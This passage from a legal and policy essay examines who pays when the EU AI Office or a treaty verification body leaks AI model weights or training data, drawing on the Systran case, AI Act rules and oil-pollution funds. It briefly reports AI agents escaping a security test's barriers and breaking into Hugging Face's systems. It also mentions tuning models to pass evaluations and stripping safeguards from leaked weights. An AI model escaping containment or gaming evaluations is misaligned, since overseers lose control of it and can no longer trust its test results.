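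The General Court agreed in 2010 and awarded Systran €12,001,000. It held that know-how counts as a business secret, and that disclosing it to even one outsider can cause serious harm. A company that gives the Commission technical information for one purpose can therefore expect it not to pass the information to others for a different purpose. The award consisted of €7 million for the licence fees Systran could have charged, €5 million for the effect on its sales and growth, and €1,000 for non-material damage. The catalyst firm could likewise ask a court to value its recipe by estimating what the competitor would have paid for a licence.

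Systran never received the money, because in 2013 the European Court of Justice annulled the General Court's judgment for lack of jurisdiction. Deciding whether the disclosure was lawful required interpreting the many contracts that Systran and its predecessors had signed with the Commission since 1975. This made the dispute contractual, and contractual disputes with the EU belong in national courts unless the contract provides otherwise. The Commission had also challenged the findings on causation and the size of the award, but the Court did not need to consider those arguments. The ruling came more than six years after Systran sued, and Systran had to pay the costs of both sets of proceedings.

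A firm that admits inspectors because the law requires it should not face this obstacle. But if it also signs a detailed agreement on how the institution will handle the firm's secrets, a later dispute may depend on that agreement and end up in a different court. Naming the EU courts in the agreement would be sensible.

### The Commission's access to AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows an evaluation to check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety. The Commission can request a model's source code, which may be a very valuable secret. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to €15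 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

More detailed rules came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to also ask for access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to the computers that run it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's employees have, if this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

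Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. They may request only the data they strictly need, must have adequate and effective cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need them. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and the 2026 regulation places them under the same duties. The Commission must assess each expert's security arrangements before the appointment. A developer can object that an expert does not meet the legal criteria but cannot veto the appointment, whereas a state can reject an OPCW inspector without giving a reason.

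The Commission can also disclose secrets lawfully. If it takes steps to fine a developer, that developer may see the evidence, which could include a rival's documents. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the documents in full but are not allowed to share the contents with their client. If one of them did so anyway, the rival would probably have to sue that person, because the Commission would have followed its rules. A company that fails to identify its secrets when the Commission asks may lose all protection for them.

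### What a developer would have to prove

If a developer gave the Commission access to a model's weights and a copy appeared on a file-sharing site six months later, the developer would have to trace that copy to the Commission. The weights might equally have come from one of the developer's own employees or from the company that hosts the model, and the IMG case suggests that a claim for compensation would fail if the source remained unknown.

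The 2026 regulation could make this harder to prove. The Commission may tell a developer to disable logs that would record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This is reasonable because a developer that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them, but the same logs might show who had copied the weights. The developer could ask the court to order the Commission to produce any records it had kept. The developer could also make tiny, harmless changes to the weights it provides so that it could recognise that copy later.

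The developer would then have to show a sufficiently serious breach. An official who gave the weights to a rival would have broken a clear ban on disclosure. If hackers had stolen them from the Commission, the developer would have to rely on the Commission's duty to have adequate cybersecurity, which leaves it some choice of methods. A court might excuse a failure to stop a new kind of attack, but not a decision to leave a known flaw open for a year. The theft alone would not be enough. New Law Journal's *Holcim (Romania) SA v European Commission* reports that the Court of Justice rejected a company's claim, based partly on strict liability (liability without fault), over allegedly stolen emission allowances.

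Compensation would also be harder to get if an official secretly sold the weights, because the EU pays only for damage its staff cause in the performance of their duties. In *Sayag v Leduc* (1969), which concerned an official who had a car accident while driving visitors to a nuclear site, the Court of Justice limited this liability to acts that are a necessary extension of an institution's tasks. The Commission could argue that selling secrets is not such an act. The developer would have a stronger case if it argued that the Commission failed to supervise the official or limit his access. The developer could make the same argument about an outside expert, though the Commission might also dispute whether the expert counted as one of its staff.

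Finally, the developer would have to prove its loss and show that the leak had caused it. It might point to customers who had cancelled their contracts and run the free copy instead. The Commission could answer that those customers had left for a better or cheaper rival model. It could also argue that the developer had been careless, for example by supplying a complete copy of the weights when the Commission had asked only to test the model on the developer's own computers. If a court agreed that the developer had been careless, it could reduce the award, as happened in Adams's case.

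## Who would bear the loss if AI weights or training data leaked

No treaty yet sends international inspectors to AI developers, but researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could check, for example, that a country is not training models above an agreed size. Their proposals would expose some of companies' most valuable files to a verification body. Almost all of this research is about detecting violations, and very little is about what happens if the verification body leaks a file.

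### What a verification body might hold

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers would declare their model weights, their training code, the data used to train and run their models, intermediate results, and records of how heavily they had used their chips. Technology that keeps the contents secret would let the inspecting body check a file without its staff reading or copying it.

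*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body to check compliance. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer's country would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data, and supply copies of the model on request, including the finished version.

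New models this small would be worth little to a thief. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach the upper limit. At $2 per chip per hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one estimate, that computing would cost less than $600,000. But the draft also lets developers train their existing models further, by up to 10²³ operations. If the extra training exceeded 10²² operations, the technical body could ask for a copy of the result, which would contain the whole original model. The body could therefore hold a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars before the treaty existed.

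Other checks require the developer to share less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one in which the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and records which data it used at each point. The verifier then reruns a few segments of the training to see whether they lead from one snapshot to the next. An early snapshot is probably worthless to a competitor, but one from the last week of training is nearly the finished model.

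The least revealing option is to collect only digital fingerprints, or hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the file. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing the data that passes between a group of AI computers and the outside world. A thief cannot work back from a hash to the weights, so a leaked list of hashes would do little harm. It could still embarrass a developer, because a publisher could hash one of its e-books and check the list, and a match would show that the developer had used that exact file.

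### The missing rules on leaks

None of the fifteen articles in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft sets out how to investigate a leak of a company's secrets or who would pay for the loss. The draft requires the technical body to take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but the only unauthorised disclosure it expressly makes a violation is revealing a whistleblower's identity.

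A country could complain to the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The procedure seems to assume that the accused is another country, since the Council's responses include sanctions and taking away a country's AI chips. If the technical body leaked an American developer's model, the United States would have no obvious procedure to use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they discuss compensation only for chips, which the American government might take from their owners under the constitutional clause that Monsanto relied on.

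The draft would also permit some transfers that a developer would regard as leaks. The technical body must pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China, without filtering. Another article prevents countries from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees, but it does not mention training code or data. An American developer's code could therefore reach the Chinese government without anyone breaking a rule, so the developer would have no breach to complain about.

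Baker and colleagues deliberately don't address which organisation should do the checking, which also leaves open most of the question of who would be responsible for a leak. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight verification proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. It sorts the measures for monitored facilities into five groups, such as watching what chips do and approving training runs in advance, but none of the groups is compensation for leaks.

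Who bears the loss also depends on who employs the inspectors. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, a study of 31 arms control agreements, found that the parties carried out 58 of 61 verification mechanisms in bilateral agreements. In multilateral agreements, a body set up by the treaty carried out about a quarter of the mechanisms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft combines the two approaches by requiring American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored training run in person. If one of them stole a model, the natural defendant would be the inspector's own government, which would have state immunity. A treaty rule on leaks by the technical body's staff might not cover that inspector.

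### Keeping the files on the developer's premises

The simplest way to reduce the loss is for the verification body to hold as little confidential data as possible. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the verifier supplies and guards, inside a room that the developer controls. The verifier tests the developer's files on the cluster, and only a brief result comes out, such as whether the model complies. The developer can search people as they leave and line the room with metal to block radio signals.

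This works well for weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the connection out of the room carried only 1,000 bytes a second, sending the whole model would take about 63 years. An inspector could memorise the chemical firm's catalyst recipe but not a model's weights, so the AI developer is safer in this respect.

An improvement in training methods that makes training much cheaper may take up only a few lines of code, which a human auditor can read and remember. Baker and colleagues suggest using fixed test programs, which both sides can examine beforehand, but such programs cannot follow up on a surprise as a person could. They also mention an idea from *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) to physically isolate auditors who volunteer for it, which would protect a secret only while the isolation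 lasted.

AI agents might eventually replace human auditors, with the advantage that the verifier can wipe their memory afterwards. But they can also leak information nobody asked them to disclose. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past the barriers around an internal security test, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A secrecy agreement cannot bind an agent, and it would be odd to call one a member of staff. A treaty that used AI auditors would therefore need to make someone answerable for what they did, most sensibly the body that ran them.

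Parts of this technology already exist. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected a program together, then ran it on data they kept private from each other. The hardware is a weak point. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security features of this kind made by Intel and a competitor.

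Some proposals would reduce the inspectors' access further. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they might examine only a random sample of chips, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours keeping a model's weights in a few monitored places that are secure even against insiders. If the inspection body never has a copy, it is much less likely to be the source of a leak. The developer would then share responsibility for the site of the leak, and a court might reduce its compensation for that reason.

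### How weights differ from a recipe

The competitor in State B that got the catalyst recipe still had to buy equipment, make the catalyst and get the process working. Someone who copies AI weights gets a finished product that performs exactly as well as the original, and needs only enough computers to run it.

A court could order the competitor to stop using the catalyst, and a chemical plant is hard to hide, so the firm might still limit its losses months later. Weights on a file-sharing site may reach thousands of people in a day, and no court can recall every copy. An order is useful only while a single buyer has the file, so a prompt warning is much more valuable than in the chemical case.

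Weights can also leak from more places, because a developer may run the same model in several data centres, some owned by other companies, and many employees may have access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts is only modest reassurance, since a government that stole a model would probably use it quietly.

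The largest difference is the possible harm to strangers. A stolen catalyst might benefit customers by making the product cheaper, whereas a stolen model could help criminals break into a hospital's computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that many safeguards are in the weights, so someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version. The victims' losses would be unrelated to what the developer spent or expected to earn.

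These victims would find it hard to prove that the leak caused their losses. The hospital would have to show that the criminals had used the leaked model and could not have done the same damage with another. If a freely available model was nearly as capable, the leak may have changed little. If the leaked model was far more dangerous than anything else available, causation would be easier to prove, but the losses could exceed what a verification body could pay.

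### The value of a leaked model

Closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The OPCW (2025) set its 2026 budget at €82.9 million, or about $95 million at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. Of that, €33.2 million is for verification. A model that cost $300 million to develop would therefore exceed three years of the OPCW's entire budget.

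Suppose a developer in State A spends $300 million on such a model. A year later it trains the model a little further, and a verification body takes a copy to its own offices for testing. One of the body's technicians copies the file to a private drive, which the access log records. Three weeks later the model appears on a file-sharing site. The technician denies having published it. The leaked file is the newest version, which existed in only four places: the developer's own computers, a cloud company's data centre, a government laboratory in State A, and the verification body.

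*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes weights as an asset "worth their training cost", which would put the loss at $300 million. Training cost is a poor measure of the damage because the developer can still run the model and charge for it, and has lost only exclusive use. It also doesn't reflect the model's age. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If the developer's other costs fell equally fast, a rival could build an equivalent model for $100 million after one year and $33 million after two. Salaries and data probably don't get cheaper that quickly, so these figures are likely too low, but a buyer would be unwilling to pay much more than the cost of building a substitute.

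Lost profit is a better measure, though harder to establish. Suppose the developer had expected the model to earn $150 million in profit over the next year and $60 million the year after. With free copies in circulation, it now expects $70 million and $20 million, a loss of $120 million. The verification body might argue that free rival models would have reduced the expected profits to $110 million and $30 million anyway, so the leak cost the developer only $50 million.

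A court could also estimate the loss from what a rival would have paid for a licence, as the General Court did for Systran's software. That method suits a leak to one competitor but not publication, because no sensible developer would sell a licence that let everyone have the model for free.

The same leak can thus support a claim of $50 million to $300 million. If a tribunal accepted the developer's figure of $120 million, the award would exceed the OPCW's annual budget by about a quarter.

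### The example under four sets of rules

The OPCW, American and nuclear rules do not apply to an AI verification body, but a future treaty could copy any of them. EU law already governs the European Commission's access to AI models.

Under the OPCW's rules, the head of the body would investigate and could probably prove a violation but not a breach, as in the catalyst case. Even if a breach were proved, the body would owe nothing for a leak by its staff, and the developer would bear the whole $120 million loss.

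The American law would be the most promising for the developer if Congress extended it to AI inspections. The log would help make a prima facie case that an official had taken the model without authorisation. The government would then have to show that the model had not leaked that way, which might be difficult with three other possible sources and no confession. However, the developer would receive the model's market value at the time the technician took it, which might be nearer $100 million than $120 million. Congress would also need to revise one factor that the court considers, whether similar technology appeared elsewhere soon after the inspection, because AI companies often match each other's abilities within months without any theft.

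Under the nuclear model, State A could take the body to arbitration and argue that a body taking "every precaution" would not let a technician attach a private drive to a computer holding a $300 million model. That seems right, and the body would struggle to rebut it. State A would still have to show that the file on the internet came from that drive.

The developer could sue in its own name in the EU courts, but it would face the same gap in the evidence that defeated IMG's claim over a leaked report. Its evidence is better than IMG's because it has a log and a suspect, though a court could reasonably decide either way.

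| Rules | Who pays the developer | Who decides | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Nobody, if staff caused the leak | The Director-General investigates, and the Confidentiality Commission can recommend a remedy | For a finding of breach, that the model reached an unauthorised person through the technician |
| United States | The United States | The Court of Federal Claims | The developer must link an official to the loss, then the government must disprove the claim |
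| Nuclear safeguards | The verification body | Probably an arbitration tribunal, if State A brings the claim | That the body failed to take every precaution, and that this caused the loss |
| European Union | The EU | The EU courts | A sufficiently serious breach, actual damage and a direct causal link |

The EU and the United States could afford $120 million. An independent body with a budget like the OPCW's could not, so its members would have to pay a tribunal's award. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, the members of the Executive Council fund the regular budget. If the United States and China split the cost equally, each would pay $60 million, and American taxpayers would cover half of an American developer's loss.

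### Training data

A leak of training data would affect people who have never dealt with the verification body. The developer might have licensed some of the data from publishers, copied some from the web, and received some from its customers. Each group could have a different complaint.

The developer's own claim is for the work of collecting and cleaning the data, which a competitor would get for free. Part of its loss might not deserve compensation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If leaked files revealed that a developer had done something similar, the leak might lead to a lawsuit, but the developer would owe the money because it had infringed copyright, so a verification body should not have to reimburse the developer.

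Copyright holders would have a stronger claim if the leak released unpublished or expensive material. A newspaper that had licensed its archive to the developer could lose subscribers who were now able to read the archive for free. The leak would cause almost no additional loss for a novel that pirate sites already offered.

People whose personal information was in the data could also suffer. European data protection law requires organisations to report many breaches to the authorities, and to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It also gives those people a right to compensation, although an international organisation may not be covered by that law, or may be immune from lawsuits under it. If the data contained the medical records of a million people and each received $100, compensation would total $100 million, nearly as much as the developer's claim for its weights.

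The two kinds of leak also overlap, because outsiders can sometimes extract passages of training data from the weights. *Beyond Disclosure* points out that nobody can find and delete a person's data in a model's weights the way they could in an ordinary database. The developer could retrain its own model without the person's records, but the leaked copies would still contain whatever the original had learned from them. Someone whose medical history was in the training data might therefore have a claim after a leak of weights alone. They would need to show that their details could be recovered, which a tester could try to do by prompting the leaked model.

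Verifiers can often avoid holding the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers store a small random sample, delete it after a few days if the checks find nothing wrong, or let large customers keep their own records until the verifier asks for them. These measures would reduce both the chance of a leak and the number of possible claimants.

### Where the money could come from

Suppose a leak costing $120 million happened once every 20 years among all the developers a body inspected. The average cost would be $6 million a year, which is affordable. It would be harder to have $120 million available in the year of the leak.

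The body could build up a reserve, but at $6 million a year it would take 20 years to save enough for one leak, and a leak could happen long before then. The OPCW has a Working Capital Fund to cover cash shortages, with a target of €8 million to €9 million. A reserve of that size would cover only about 8% of the developer's claim. Member states may also be slow to fill a reserve, since 32 OPCW members were behind on their contributions in November 2025.

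Insurance would solve the timing problem. An insurer might charge $9 million a year to cover losses that average $6 million a year, with the difference going to its costs and profit. But it would have almost no past thefts to base the price on. Policies also commonly exclude war, and many limit cover for cyberattacks by governments, which are among the most likely thieves of AI models.

A levy on developers would have a precedent in the oil industry. Under international conventions, a shipowner must pay for oil pollution without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship, and large tankers must carry insurance. If the shipowner's payment doesn't cover the damage, the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay more, using contributions from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. If ten AI developers each had a $120 million model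 under inspection, a levy of 0.5% of each model's value would raise the necessary $6 million, at $600,000 per developer.

A home-state guarantee would extend the American and German approach. It would need no new international fund, and a rich state could pay at once. But the home state is harder to identify with AI. A company in State A may run its model in a data centre in State C, where inspectors examine it. If State C had to guarantee compensation, small countries might refuse to host foreign data centres. If State A had to, it would be responsible for an inspection it had not supervised.

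A capped fund could combine these sources. For each loss, the verification body might pay the first $5 million from its own budget, the developer might bear 10% of the total, and the fund might pay the rest, up to $100 million. If the loss were $120 million, the developer would receive $105 million and bear $15 million, made up of its $12 million share and the $3 million above the fund's cap.

| Source of money | Valuation | Causation | False claims | Carelessness |
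|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | The body has an interest in a low figure | The body has an interest in denying that it was the source | The body has good reason to check | The body loses its own savings, but a fully compensated developer has little to lose |
| Insurance | The policy can fix a value in advance | The insurer gains by contesting the source | Insurers have experience of fraud | The insurer can demand better security and raise the price after a lapse |
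| Levy on developers | Developers can declare a value and pay the levy on it | The fund need not depend on blaming one person | Rival developers have reason to object | The body has no money at stake |
| Home-state guarantee | National courts apply their usual methods | The state can accept the burden of proof | The state may find it convenient to believe its own company | The state can supervise visits on its territory, but not the body's offices |
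| Capped fund | The cap limits the cost of an exaggerated claim | The fund can cover leaks from an unknown office | Developers bear part of every loss | The body and the developer both lose money |

The capped fund looks the best of these for a body that inspects several large developers, though it would need careful rules.

### Rules for a capped fund

Valuation would be easier if the developer had to declare a value before any leak. An annual levy on the declared value would discourage exaggeration. At 0.5%, a developer would pay $1.5 million a year on a declaration of $300 million and $600,000 on one of $120 million. The insured value should also fall as the model ages, perhaps to a third of the previous year's figure each year, in line with the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Otherwise a developer could profit from the leak of an obsolete model insured for far more than it was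 worth.

The oil funds offer a useful rule for causation. They can pay for pollution even if nobody identifies the ship, as long as the claimant proves that the oil came from a ship. An AI fund could likewise pay if the leaked file came from a copy made for verification, without requiring the developer to show which official or office lost it.

To make this possible, the developer could put identifying marks in the weights it supplies, as it might for the European Commission. But marking the weights changes their hash, so the copy would fail a check against the declared fingerprint. The two sides would have to record both hashes and confirm that the models behave alike. A careful thief with two differently marked copies could also find the marks by comparing them.

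Sometimes the source of the leak would remain uncertain. Suppose investigators thought there was a 45% chance that the technician had published the file. A court that required the developer's account to be more likely than not would award nothing, but at 55% it would award the full $120 million. A fund could instead pay in proportion to the probability, which would give $54 million at 45% and $66 million at 55%. This seems fairer when the evidence is close, but it would also reward weak claims, since a 5% chance would be worth $6 million. A minimum probability of perhaps 25% would exclude most of these claims.

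False claims about what had leaked would be easy to expose if the file was public, because anyone could compare it with the declared fingerprint, but harder if the developer accused a rival of secretly running an altered version. The developer could also publish its own model and blame the inspectors, or a government could arrange a leak to discredit the verification body. Access logs that neither side can change alone would help detect such staged leaks. The developer's 10% share of the loss would also discourage it from staging one, because it would receive less than the model was worth, provided that the declared value was accurate.

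The UN General Assembly's *Third-party liability* (1998) offers another safeguard, a six-month deadline for claims that runs from the damage or its discovery. The same resolution set the $50,000 limit on most claims for injury or death in peacekeeping operations. The United Nations had good reason to limit its exposure, since a 1996 report by the Secretary-General had estimated that claims against its forces in the former Yugoslavia would cost $15.5 million to settle. A six-month deadline would be reasonable for weights posted on a public website, but it should run from discovery, because a secret buyer could use a model for years before the developer found out. The limit per person would be harder to apply, since one company may suffer most of the loss.

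The oil funds can reduce or refuse compensation if the claimant's negligence contributed to the damage. An AI fund could do the same to a developer that unnecessarily sent out a complete copy of its weights. The body's $5 million contribution would give it some reason to be careful, as long as its members did not automatically replace the money. The fund could also refuse to cover a body that had not met basic security standards, but this would punish the developer for someone else's fault. A better rule would have the fund pay the developer and recover the money from the body's members.

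Third-party claims could still exceed the money in the fund. When claims after an oil spill exceed the compensation cap, every claimant receives the same proportion of their loss. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the oil spill fund at first paid 15% of each established loss. If criminals used a leaked model to cause $900 million of damage and the developer claimed another $100 million, a $100 million fund would pay 10% of each claim. The developer would receive $10 million, and a hospital that suffered $2 million of the damage would receive $200,000.

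Separate limits for developers, people in the training data and victims of misuse would prevent one group from using up the money meant for another, but would not ensure that the total was enough. Only governments could cover the losses from misuse on a very large scale, and they would have to decide before the first inspection whether they were willing to. *The third-party liability of international organisations*, a Leiden University dissertation, calls for a "complete remedy system" to counterbalance an organisation's immunity. A fund that left out the victims of a dangerous model would not be complete, because it would exclude the largest losses.
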